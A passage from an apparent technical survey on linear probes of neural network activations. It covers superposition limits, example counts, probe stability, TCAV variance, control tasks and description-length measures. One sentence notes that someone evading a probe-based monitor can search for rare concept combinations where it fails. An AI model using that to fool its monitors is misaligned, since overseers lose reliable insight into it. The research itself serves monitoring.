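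A cruder argument avoids the unknown constants. Suppose each probe is scaled to score 1 for its own concept. The table of every probe's score for every concept then has ones on the diagonal and rank at most d, so its squared entries add up to at least m²/d, and those in some row add up to at least m/d. With d = 4,096, that is 244. But if no combination of active concepts may push a score across its threshold, the squares in a row can add up to only about m/k² plus 3 or 4, or about 105. So 4,096 dimensions are indeed too few, and at least about 9,500 are needed.

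A layer needs far fewer dimensions when few concepts are active at once. With the random construction, a layer of 4,096 dimensions can store a million present-or-absent concepts, and linear probes can read each one without error, as long as no more than four are ever active together. With 100 active together, the same construction would need about 2.2 million dimensions, so it would be simpler to give each concept its own dimension, which would take only a million.

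### Every input or a typical input

These bounds let an adversary choose which concepts are active. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks instead what happens when the active concepts are chosen without regard to their directions. The directions are random and have length 1, and each probe is the concept's own direction. For any fixed set of k active concepts with strengths of at most 1, and without other noise, all m scores are within ε of the true strengths with probability at least 1 − δ if

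d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The required number of dimensions is of order k log m rather than k² log m. The proof shows that the interference in one score behaves like a Gaussian variable with variance at most k/d, then adds up the chances of failure over the m probes. For a million concepts with 100 active, ε = ½ and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. With the same m, ε and δ, a layer of 4,096 dimensions can handle 26 active concepts, compared with four when the guarantee has to cover every input. If only one particular probe has to be right, the layer can handle 96.

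The results of Garg and colleagues and of Vompa are consistent. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 active concepts from a million. Vompa's guarantee applies to each of these sets separately, so a typical random arrangement of directions fails on a small share of them. To guarantee that it fails on none, we must also add up the chance of failure over all the sets. This raises the logarithm in the formula from 19 to about 1,040, which accounts for the extra factor of k and raises the requirement from 15,300 dimensions to about 830,000.

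Vompa compared a Gaussian estimate of the failure rate with simulations of up to 4,096 concepts in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. The estimate closely matched the measured rate when failures were rare.

The typical case is the relevant one for a probe that has to do well on average, but only if real inputs resemble it, which they may not. Vompa points out that concepts which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. Their interference then helps with ordinary inputs but could mislead a probe about "Christmas in July". People who want to evade a monitor can also search for the rare combinations on which it fails.

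### How many examples interference costs

We can substitute the variance k/d into the Gaussian formula for difference-of-means probes. The result is an illustration, not a published finding. The calculation assumes random directions of length 1, many more concepts than dimensions, and k other concepts active with strength 1 in every input.

The two class averages then differ by a_i, which has length 1, so ‖μ‖ is ½ before rescaling. The other concepts contribute a total variance of k, spread evenly over d directions, or k/d in each. Dividing by this noise level gives ‖μ‖² = d/(4k), and the formula becomes

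error rate ≈ Φ(−√(d/(4k)) / √(1 + 4k/n)).

The learning curve bends at n = 4k, whatever the width of the layer. With 100 active concepts, that is 400 examples:

| Dimensions d | n = 100 | n = 400 | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 24% | 13% | 5.5% |
| 4,096 | 7.6% | 1.2% | 0.07% |
| 16,384 | 0.2% | under 0.001% | practically 0 |

The number of labels needed therefore depends on how many concepts are active, and the layer's width determines the floor in the last column. A wider layer has a lower floor, as long as it does not have more active concepts. As in the few-shot theory of Sorscher and colleagues, extra dimensions help because the total variance is fixed.

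The table is for two equally common classes. If 100 of a million concepts are active in each input, the average concept appears in only one input in 10,000. A probe on 4,096 numbers with its threshold halfway between the class averages gives false alarms on 0.07% of inputs, or about seven for every real case. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 of the concept's strength cuts the false alarms to about four per million inputs, but the probe then misses about 3% of the real cases.

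### Combinations that the training data leaves out

So far, the other active concepts have been unrelated to the one the probe is meant to detect. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested what happens when some combinations of concepts never occur in training. They generated artificial activations from random directions, with k active concepts whose strengths lay between 0 and 1. The task was to decide whether the strength of concept 1 was above ½. In training, whenever concept 1 was active, the other active concepts all came from the first half of the list. In the test, they all came from the second half. Concepts from the second half appeared in training, but never with concept 1. Guessing would be right half the time in the test.

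With 100 concepts, ten active at once and 47 dimensions, a linear probe trained on 1,000 or more examples was right in about 68% of the held-out combinations. By the variance formula, a probe that used the true direction of concept 1 would be right about 80% of the time, so interference alone does not explain the lower score.

A simplified version of the experiment shows how the missing combinations do their damage. Suppose that every active concept has strength 1, that k others accompany concept 1, and that the researcher averages unlimited examples. Concepts from the first half are then more common among the positive examples than among the negative ones, and those from the second half are less common. The difference of means is therefore not a₁ but

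a₁ + (k/m) × (sum of first-half directions − sum of second-half directions).

On average, positive training examples score 1 + k²/m and negative ones score 0. Held-out positives, whose companions come from the second half, average only 1 − k²/m. With k = 10 and m = 100, that is 0, the same as the negative training examples. More examples of the same kind would only bring the probe closer to the wrong direction, but a few examples of the missing combinations would start to correct it.

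The probe can still rank positives above negatives even when its threshold fails. In the simplified version, negative examples with companions from the second half score −1, so they rank below the positives. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.93 on held-out combinations, even with 10,000 concepts.

This particular bias shrinks as the list of concepts grows, because it is spread over half the list. With a million concepts and 100 active, k²/m is only 0.01. Real datasets are more likely to link a concept to a few specific others, for example if all the false statements are about geography, and that kind of bias doesn't shrink.

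### Nonlinear readers and the directions they need

The task with held-out combinations was solvable. Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an oracle method the true directions of all the concepts. For each activation, the oracle used FISTA, an iterative algorithm, to search for a small set of active concepts that would reproduce that activation. It was right in about 97% of the held-out combinations, for lists of 50 to 10,000 concepts. It does not depend on which concepts occurred together in training, because it searches separately for each activation.

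Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so a practical method has to learn them. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained a classifier on the outputs of SAEs, it did no better than a probe on the raw activations. In the experiment with 100 concepts it did worse, and increasing the training examples from 100 to 100,000 did not close the gap.

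Vompa suggests that this failure occurs because an ordinary SAE is itself limited by linear accessibility, since it picks the active concepts in a single linear step followed by a cut-off. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by keeping an SAE's learned directions and replacing the single step with the oracle's search. Performance barely improved, so the main problem in their experiments was that the SAEs had learned the wrong directions. With 5,000 concepts, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. One type of SAE that always selected the right number of active concepts picked the wrong ones 97% of the time.

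An older method, which alternates between searching for the active concepts and updating the directions, did better on small problems. With 100 concepts, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly from 1,000 unlabelled examples, and a classifier using its output was right on 88% of held-out combinations, compared with 68% for the linear probe. But with 10,000 concepts, its output matched the true concepts poorly, and it did worse than the linear probe. Nonlinear reading therefore avoids the shortage of labels but requires learning thousands of directions, which no method in these experiments managed at scale.

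Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on eight text-classification datasets, such as product reviews and news topics, using activations from two language models. Each dataset had 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples in the case of Pythia-70M, the smaller model. The table shows average test accuracy:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations (linear probe) | 92.21% | 95.62% |
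| SAE | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Alternating method | 92.38% | 95.79% |

The alternating method beat the linear probe by 0.17 percentage points on both models, or about two more correct answers per thousand. On Gemma-2-2B, it did better on six of the eight datasets. All the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether linear probes on language models fail on new combinations. It does suggest that, for common, clearly labelled properties of text, the available nonlinear methods can recover only a little accuracy that a linear probe loses to interference.

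## Refitting studies: how much the learned direction changes from sample to sample

Getting the same direction from a fresh sample usually takes many more examples than getting a low error rate. Suppose two researchers each label their own n examples and build a difference-of-means probe. In the model with two round clouds, whose averages are μ and −μ, each direction is μ plus an error with a squared length of about d/n. The two errors are nearly perpendicular to μ and to each other, so the cosine similarity of the two probes is about

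‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + d/n).

For a layer of 4,096 numbers with ‖μ‖ = 2, this gives:

| Examples n | Error rate | Similarity of two refits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.5% | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 2.8% | 0.91 |

The difference is even larger for well-separated concepts. When ‖μ‖ = 4, a probe trained on 50 examples has an error rate of about 5%, but two such probes have a similarity of only 0.16. Raising the similarity to 0.9 takes about 2,300 examples.

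Monitors can still work when the learned direction changes from sample to sample because they use only the probe's scores, but explanations of a network and steering (adding the direction to its activations) depend on the direction itself.

### Different directions with the same scores

Two probes can have very different weights and still make nearly the same decisions if the weights differ along directions in which the activations hardly vary. Suppose a layer has two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.92, but the correlation between the probes' scores is 0.995 because the second number contributes so little. Labels therefore provide very little information about the second weight.

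Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend a measure that takes this into account:

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

where u and v are the two weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in a chosen dataset. This is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on that dataset. Ying and colleagues trained logistic probes on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, then tested them on other datasets. They compared each probe with one trained on the test dataset itself. The new measure predicted the AUROC almost linearly, with an R² (the share of the variation that a straight line explains) of at least 0.93 in every condition. With ordinary cosine similarity, R² was as low as 0.06. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that activations for truthfulness datasets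 had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so noise in the other dimensions can hide real agreement between probes.

Two probes with nearly identical scores may have different effects when used for steering. Adding a vector to an activation shifts it along all of the vector's components, including those along which activations normally hardly vary, and this may affect later layers.

### How similar refitted directions are in practice

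A probe's direction can change greatly when it is refitted on a different sample, even with hundreds of examples. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten logistic probes for toxic responses in Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, each on a different set of 500 examples. The average cosine similarity between two of these probes was 0.25. After ordinary fine-tuning of the model, probes of this kind still had an AUROC of about 0.96 to 0.97.

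Averages of differences between paired activations appear to be more stable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors built from random subsets of various sizes, 25 per size, with a reference vector built from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Pairing probably helps because anything the two inputs have in common cancels out.

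The description suggests that the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. If so, these figures overstate how well independent refits would agree. A similarity of 0.9 to the reference would correspond to about 0.76 between two vectors computed from separate sets of 100 pairs.

The similarity between refits of a direction is easier to interpret alongside the similarity between directions for different concepts. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) describes directions for emotions in a speech model, built separately from two halves of a group of ten speakers. The "happy" directions from the two halves had a similarity of 0.60, but "happy" from one half and "surprise" from the other were almost as similar, at 0.59. For "angry", the figures were 0.65 and 0.60. For "sad", the similarity between halves exceeded the similarity to the nearest other emotion by 0.58. Steering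 reached the intended emotion when this gap was large and failed when it was small.

### What happens as the number of random examples grows

Wenkmann and Garreau studied the usual way of building a concept activation vector, in which concept examples are scarce and random ones are easy to get. They held a set of n₊ concept examples fixed and drew N random examples for each refit. They proved that as N grows, the weights of a penalised logistic probe become approximately Gaussian around a fixed limit, and the sum of their variances falls in proportion to 1/N.

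The theorem has four assumptions:

1. In every direction from the average of the concept examples, there is some minimum share of random activations.
2. The probe's baseline probability for the concept shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as it should when the concept examples become a tiny share of the data.
3. The weights converge to a fixed vector. Wenkmann and Garreau call this their central assumption, so the theorem gives the speed of convergence but doesn't prove that the weights converge.
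4. Extremely large activations are rare. This holds whenever the activations are bounded.

The proof also shows what the limit depends on. Let w be the limiting weights and x̄ the average of the concept examples. If we give each random activation z a weight proportional to e^(w·z), the weighted average of the random activations is

x̄ − (λ/n₊)w,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With enough random examples, logistic regression therefore uses the concept examples only through their number and their average, and any error in that average remains.

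For the difference of means, the result is exact at any sample size. The average of the concept examples is fixed, so only the average of the N random activations varies. Its total variance is tr(Σ)/N, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the random activations and the trace tr(Σ) is the sum of their variances. A probe's error rate depends on tr(Σ²) instead, so directions with little variance can together strongly affect how similar refits are while hardly affecting accuracy.

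Wenkmann and Garreau also prove a 1/N rate for linear support vector machines, but the limiting weights do not depend on the concept. Each example counts equally in the loss, so the influence of the fixed concept examples vanishes as N grows. Giving the two classes equal total weight avoids this, and the theorem for kernel support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries, uses this weighting. In the linear case without a threshold, if no activation is longer than R, replacing one random example moves the weights by at most 2R/(λN). A general inequality bounds the variance by half the sum of the squares of these N possible changes, which gives 2R²/(λ²N).

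### Experiments on images, tables and text

For each N between 10 and 300, Wenkmann and Garreau fitted 50 vectors on different random examples and added up the variances of their entries. They then fitted a curve of the form a/N + b. If the variance fell exactly as 1/N, b would be zero and going from 10 to 300 random examples would cut the variance 30-fold. The table shows the reduction calculated from their fitted curves:

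| Data and network | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ResNet-50 | 21-fold | 6.9-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Text, BERT | 30-fold | 3.9-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Census table, small network | 7.6-fold | 3.1-fold | 1.9-fold |

The image figures are averages over the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". The text concepts were groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives, and the census concept was "male". On CLIP, a network that processes both images and text, the variance of the logistic probes fell about 7-fold.

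Wenkmann and Garreau describe the variance as falling at approximately 1/N for every method and type of data. This fits the difference of means on images and text, but not the support vector machines, whose variance fell by only about 35–55% with 30 times as many random examples. These curves do not contradict the theorems for fitted probes, which describe very large N, but a researcher with 300 random examples cannot count on the 1/N rate.

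Changing the optimiser's starting point made almost no difference, so most of the variation came from which examples were randomly sampled. A heavier penalty reduced the variance but may not have made the direction more stable, because shortening a weight vector also reduces the variance of its entries. Similarly, the variance increases when logistic weights grow. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it ignores length.

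### The error from having few concept examples

The 1/N result leaves out the error that comes from the choice of concept examples. If both sets are random, Schnoor and colleagues show that the difference of means has the covariance matrix

Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/N,

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe the spread of the concept and random examples. As N grows, the second term vanishes but the first stays the same, which is why extra negative examples can at most double the value of a balanced set. With 50 concept examples and equal spread in both sets, increasing N from 50 to 300 reduces the total variance by about 42%, already close to the limit of 50%.

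Redrawing only the random examples can therefore make a direction look much more stable than it is. In the earlier example, with a layer of 4,096 numbers, ‖μ‖ = 2, 50 concept examples and unlimited random ones, every refit with the same concept examples gives the same direction. A refit with 50 different examples of the same concept would give a direction with a cosine similarity of only about 0.16 to the first.

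Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples instead, and found that the direction became more stable as the number increased in all four types of data. A stable direction can still represent something other than the intended concept, and only control experiments can detect this.

### Why a TCAV score can stay unstable

Kim and colleagues used TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to test how much stripes matter for recognising a zebra. For each picture of a zebra, the method calculates the sensitivity, which is how quickly the network's output for "zebra" rises as the activation moves in the direction for "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity. A score near 1 means moving towards "striped" almost always raises the output, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

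The variance of each sensitivity also falls as 1/N, but the TCAV score uses only its sign. If an input has a true sensitivity of q and its estimate has a standard deviation of σ/√N, the estimate is positive with probability

Φ(√N q/σ).

When q is zero, this probability is one half for every N, so the sign has variance ¼ however accurately the direction is estimated. When q is σ/100, getting the sign right 95% of the time takes about 27,000 examples. Averaging over many pictures does not solve the problem, because they all use the same estimated direction and the signs of borderline pictures can flip together.

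The effect on the TCAV score varies widely. At N = 300, Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted curves put its standard deviation at about 0.04 for logistic probes on one layer of ResNet-50 and 0.15 on one layer of BERT. For support vector machines on the census data, it was 0.32, so a score of 0.8 in one run could easily be 0.5 in the next.

### Splitting the examples or smoothing the score

One remedy is to split the random examples into s groups, compute a TCAV score from each and average the scores. Wenkmann and Garreau did this with 2,000 random examples and found that the variance of the average fell roughly as 1/s. For a given budget, they therefore recommend several runs with modest N to get a stable TCAV score, but a single difference-of-means vector that uses all the random examples to get a stable direction. Averaging runs that use the same concept examples does not remove the error those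 examples cause.

Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the data into groups makes each direction noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. The average is more stable partly because it understates clear effects. For example, if an input's estimated sensitivity would be positive 97.7% of the time with the full set of examples, it would be positive about 81% of the time with five groups and about 67% with 20.

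Their alternative, α-TCAV, estimates one direction from all the examples and replaces the yes-or-no vote with a smooth one. They divide each input's sensitivity by its estimated standard deviation to get t, and the input then contributes Φ(κt) to the score. They recommend two values of κ:

- With κ = 1, the contribution is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if all values were equally plausible beforehand.
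- With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as an average over s runs, and its variance is never larger. It equals what that average would be over all the ways the noise could be divided among the runs, given the overall direction.

For an input with a true sensitivity of zero, the variances are:

| Score | Variance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.25 |
| Average of five runs | 0.05 |
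| α-TCAV matched to five runs | 0.032 |
| α-TCAV with κ = 1 | 0.083 |

None of these variances depends on N, so the smooth score reduces the instability of neutral inputs by a constant factor, but more examples do not remove it. The instability remains because t measures the sensitivity relative to its error, and both shrink at the same rate when the true sensitivity is zero. Without this rescaling, a smooth score would settle at 0.5 for neutral inputs, but its steepness would be arbitrary.

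Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs, with ten visual attributes, ten species and 40 to 400 examples. The version matched to five runs had the lowest variance and closely followed the average of five runs, and the ranking of the concepts hardly changed. The best version depended on how they defined the true direction. The version with κ = 1 did especially well when they estimated that direction from all the reference photographs together, while the matched version was more robust when they gave each species equal weight.

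### A spectral condition for stability

Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, gives a condition for stability based on the eigenvalues of the matrix

Γ = E[xxᵀ],

the average product of an activation x with itself. Each eigenvalue is the average squared size of the activations along one principal direction. Huang assumes that the information needed for the task lies in the k directions with the largest eigenvalues. A sample gives only an estimate of Γ, and Δ is the largest error in the estimated average squared size along any direction. If Δ is large compared with the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th eigenvalues, the sample may pick out the wrong directions.

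Huang's condition for stability is that Δ is smaller than the gap, and his bound on the sine of the angle between the true and estimated subspaces is Δ/gap. Stability actually requires Δ to be less than half the gap, and the bound should be 2Δ/gap. Suppose the two eigenvalues are 5 and 4, so the gap is 1, and sampling errors change them to 4.49 and 4.51. Δ is 0.51, which meets Huang's condition, but the order has reversed and the estimated direction is perpendicular to the true one. Since Δ shrinks like 1/√n, meeting the stricter condition takes about four times as many examples.

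For activations of bounded length, the resulting number of examples is of order log d / gap². The gap can also depend on d. If activations of the same length spread over more dimensions, the eigenvalues shrink, and the gap usually shrinks with them. This count is therefore not necessarily much smaller than the earlier ones, which grow in proportion to d.

Huang tested the theory on artificial data with 100 to 1,000 examples, drawn from Gaussian and heavier-tailed distributions. The measured angles stayed within his bound, and errors rose sharply below about 500 examples. Clipping extreme values made the estimates from the heavy-tailed data more stable. He did not test the condition on neural network activations, and he notes that a probe can be stable without meeting it.

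A more basic limitation is that Γ does not depend on the labels, so for a given k the condition gives the same result for every concept. The theorem also assumes that the best weights within the k directions are already known, so it does not count the labelled examples needed to learn them.

A researcher can also find the k main directions of variation from unlabelled activations, then fit a probe with only k weights to the labelled examples. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses a similar reduction, from 2,304 dimensions to 200, before correcting a difference-of-means probe for the covariance of the activations. It uses the corrected direction only to measure accuracy, and the uncorrected direction to trace how the network computes the concept. Any such reduction loses the concept if the concept lies mainly along directions in which the activations vary little.

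## Control experiments: has the probe learned the concept or the dataset?

A probe can do well on held-out examples, and keep the same direction when refitted, without having learned the concept. In language data, this often happens because the probe memorises words. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell nouns from verbs. If each activation identifies the word it came from, the probe can learn word by word that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. The test set contains many of the same words, so held-out accuracy is high even if the network does not distinguish nouns from verbs. More training examples make the problem worse because they cover more words.

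With too few examples, a probe can miss a concept that the network represents. In the layer of 4,096 numbers with two round clouds, now with ‖μ‖ = 1, the best probe is right 84% of the time, but a difference-of-means probe built from 100 training examples is right only about 56% of the time. Guessing would do at least that well on 100 test examples about one time in seven, so a researcher could easily conclude that the network does not represent the concept. With 10,000 training examples, the same kind of probe is right 80% of the time.

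### Untrained networks as a baseline

One control is to run the same probe on an untrained network, whose weights are still random. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained and untrained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer used the activation for each word to predict the word's part of speech (45 tags) or its "supertag", a more detailed grammatical label with 1,327 possible values. Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on the full set of about 40,000 sentences, and on 10% and 1% of it. As a baseline without a network, they gave each word the tag it had most often in the training set.

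The table shows accuracy on the first layer above the word embeddings (the vectors that stand for single words), for a language model trained on 63 million sentences and for the better of two untrained networks:

| Task | Sentences | Trained | Untrained | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 40,000 | 96.7% | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| Part of speech | 4,000 | 96.0% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
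| Part of speech | 400 | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |
| Supertag | 40,000 | 93.0% | 85.4% | 71.6% |
| Supertag | 4,000 | 90.1% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| Supertag | 400 | 83.9% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

Training the network seems to add only three percentage points to part-of-speech accuracy when the probe learns from all the labels, but it adds 20 when the probe learns from 400 sentences. An untrained network's activations still contain information about the words in a sentence, in scrambled form, so a probe with enough examples can work out which words are nearby and memorise their tags. Zhang and Bowman checked this explanation by training probes to name a neighbouring word. Every trained network did worse at this than the untrained ones, so better access to neighbouring words cannot explain why the trained language model did better on grammar.

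Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) applied this baseline to BERT in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. When they randomised everything above the word embeddings, a nonlinear probe's part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 90% to 87%. Its score for parsing, which requires working out how words depend on each other, fell from 77% to 54%. An untrained network is therefore much harder to beat on concepts that depend mostly on single words than on concepts that depend on context.

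### Random labels and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the network unchanged but replaced the real labels with random ones. Their control task assigns each distinct word a random part of speech, so "the" might be labelled a verb everywhere in the training and test sets. The network's training gives it no information about these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

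They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear probe can also memorise nearly all the random ones. Making a probe linear does not prevent memorisation, since the linear probe still got 71% of the random tags right. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a large nonlinear probe did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%).

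Hewitt and Liang also cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and to 400. For parts of speech, this raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. A probe can learn a word's random tag only if the word is in its training set, whereas a real grammatical pattern carries over to new words. For the dependency task, however, the smaller training sets also greatly reduced accuracy on the real labels. Using few examples to prevent memorisation may therefore also prevent the probe from learning a harder concept.

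Selectivity can also show a difference between networks when accuracy alone would suggest almost none. Linear probes reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings, but selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. The probe on the second layer was less able to rely on word identity, so its accuracy is better evidence that the layer represents parts of speech.

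### What later work kept and disputed

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one by giving each distinct word in a multilingual dataset a random part of speech. But several objections limit what researchers can conclude from selectivity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is simply to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. The paper proposes changing the activations instead of the labels, and measuring how much information about the concept this removes. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that later work found this criterion almost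 equivalent to the control-task one, both in theory and in experiments.

Control accuracy also depends on the activations being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods when the network was random. Hewitt and Liang's results also suggest this dependence, since the same kind of linear probe got about 76% of the random tags right on the untrained network, 71% on ELMo's first layer and 65% on its second. Low selectivity can therefore result from activations that identify words clearly, rather than from a probe that is too powerful.

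Control tasks need a different design for a concept such as "this statement is false". Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. If each statement appears only once and gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new statements, so control accuracy is 50% for every probe. A researcher could instead assign random labels to something that recurs across statements, such as their topic or template.

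A network may not use a concept even if its activations contain it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data where a property never varied, so the networks did not need it. Probes could still learn to detect the property from the activations.

### Description length

Accuracy at a single training size doesn't show how hard that accuracy was to reach. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty as the length of a message. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when the prediction is confident and correct.

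Bob needs the same probe as Alice. In the *online code*, they both train it on the labels she has already sent:

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, which costs log₂ K bits each if there are K classes.
2. Both train the same probe on these labels, using the same settings and random numbers.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block of labels. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all n labels.

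With blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the total length is

t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁),

where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, and i runs from 1 to S − 1.

Suppose that Alice has 32 labels, each true or false. The table compares a concept that is easy to learn with one that is hard to learn, assuming for simplicity that a probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability:

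| Labels sent | Training labels | Easy: probability | Easy: bits | Hard: probability | Hard: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 5.9 |
| 17–32 | 16 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | 7.1 | | 15.1 |

After 16 examples, the two probes are equally good, but the code for the hard concept is more than twice as long. Sending the labels without any probe would take 32 bits.

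Voita and Titov applied the online code to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Code: real tags | Code: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

On the word embeddings, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the code for the random tags is 75% longer. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probes of different sizes and shapes. Eight of them were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags. The ranking of the first and second layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their ranking by code length did not.

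The online code also separates trained from untrained networks, even with the full training set. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy on ELMo's first layer was 97.8%, compared with 95.7% when the layers above the embeddings were random. The online code was 192 kbit for the trained network and 294 kbit for the random one. Voita and Titov got similar results from a different code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Concepts that a probe could learn from few examples also tended to need only a small probe.

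### The number of examples needed to reach a target

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that description length depends on the size of the dataset, so the ranking of two layers can reverse when a researcher collects more labels. In their artificial example, one set of activations contains a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. Another contains d random bits, and the label is whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even. The noisy copy gives 90% accuracy immediately but never improves. The random bits are useless at first, but a suitable nonlinear method can learn the rule from somewhat more than d examples and then predict every label correctly.

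They propose fixing the target instead. Their *ε-sample complexity* is the smallest n for which

L(n) ≤ ε,

where L(n) is the expected loss on new inputs, averaged over random training sets of size n. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so ε = 0.1 means that this probability is typically about 90%. Unlike the worst-case sample complexity, this number applies to one network, one concept and one fitting method, and it describes average performance instead of performance with probability 1 − δ. Whitney and colleagues note that an error rate could replace the loss.

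They tested the measures on ELMo with the part-of-speech task. The code lengths are in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each:

| ELMo layer | Code for 461 examples | Code for 474,838 examples | Examples needed for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 885 | 92,400 | more than 474,838 |
| First | 1,009 | 52,600 | 237,967 |
| Second | 1,018 | 65,500 | 474,838 |

With 461 examples, the word embeddings have the shortest code, but with the full dataset they have by far the longest. Using ε-sample complexity avoids a premature ranking, because with 461 examples its estimate for every layer is "more than 461".

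However, the researcher has to choose ε, and with a small dataset cannot tell whether a target is out of reach for every probe or just needs more labels. The result also depends on the type of probe. These counts come from a nonlinear probe that chooses among dozens of tags, so they don't estimate how many examples a linear probe needs to learn a yes-or-no concept.

### Accurate probes that rely on something else

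Besides memorising words, a probe can learn to detect things that tend to accompany the concept. In photographs, horses usually stand on grass, so a probe for "horse" can do well by detecting grass. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a probe *aligned* if it detects the concept itself rather than the things that tend to accompany it. Their 148 probes for visual concepts averaged 81% accuracy on new images.

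To see how much of this could come from other features, the researchers trained a second set of probes on images without the concept. For "horse", they collected horse-free images that the original probe had wrongly classified as horses, then trained a new probe to separate these from other horse-free images. The new probes detected the original concepts with an average accuracy of 74%. Their cosine similarity to the original probes averaged 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

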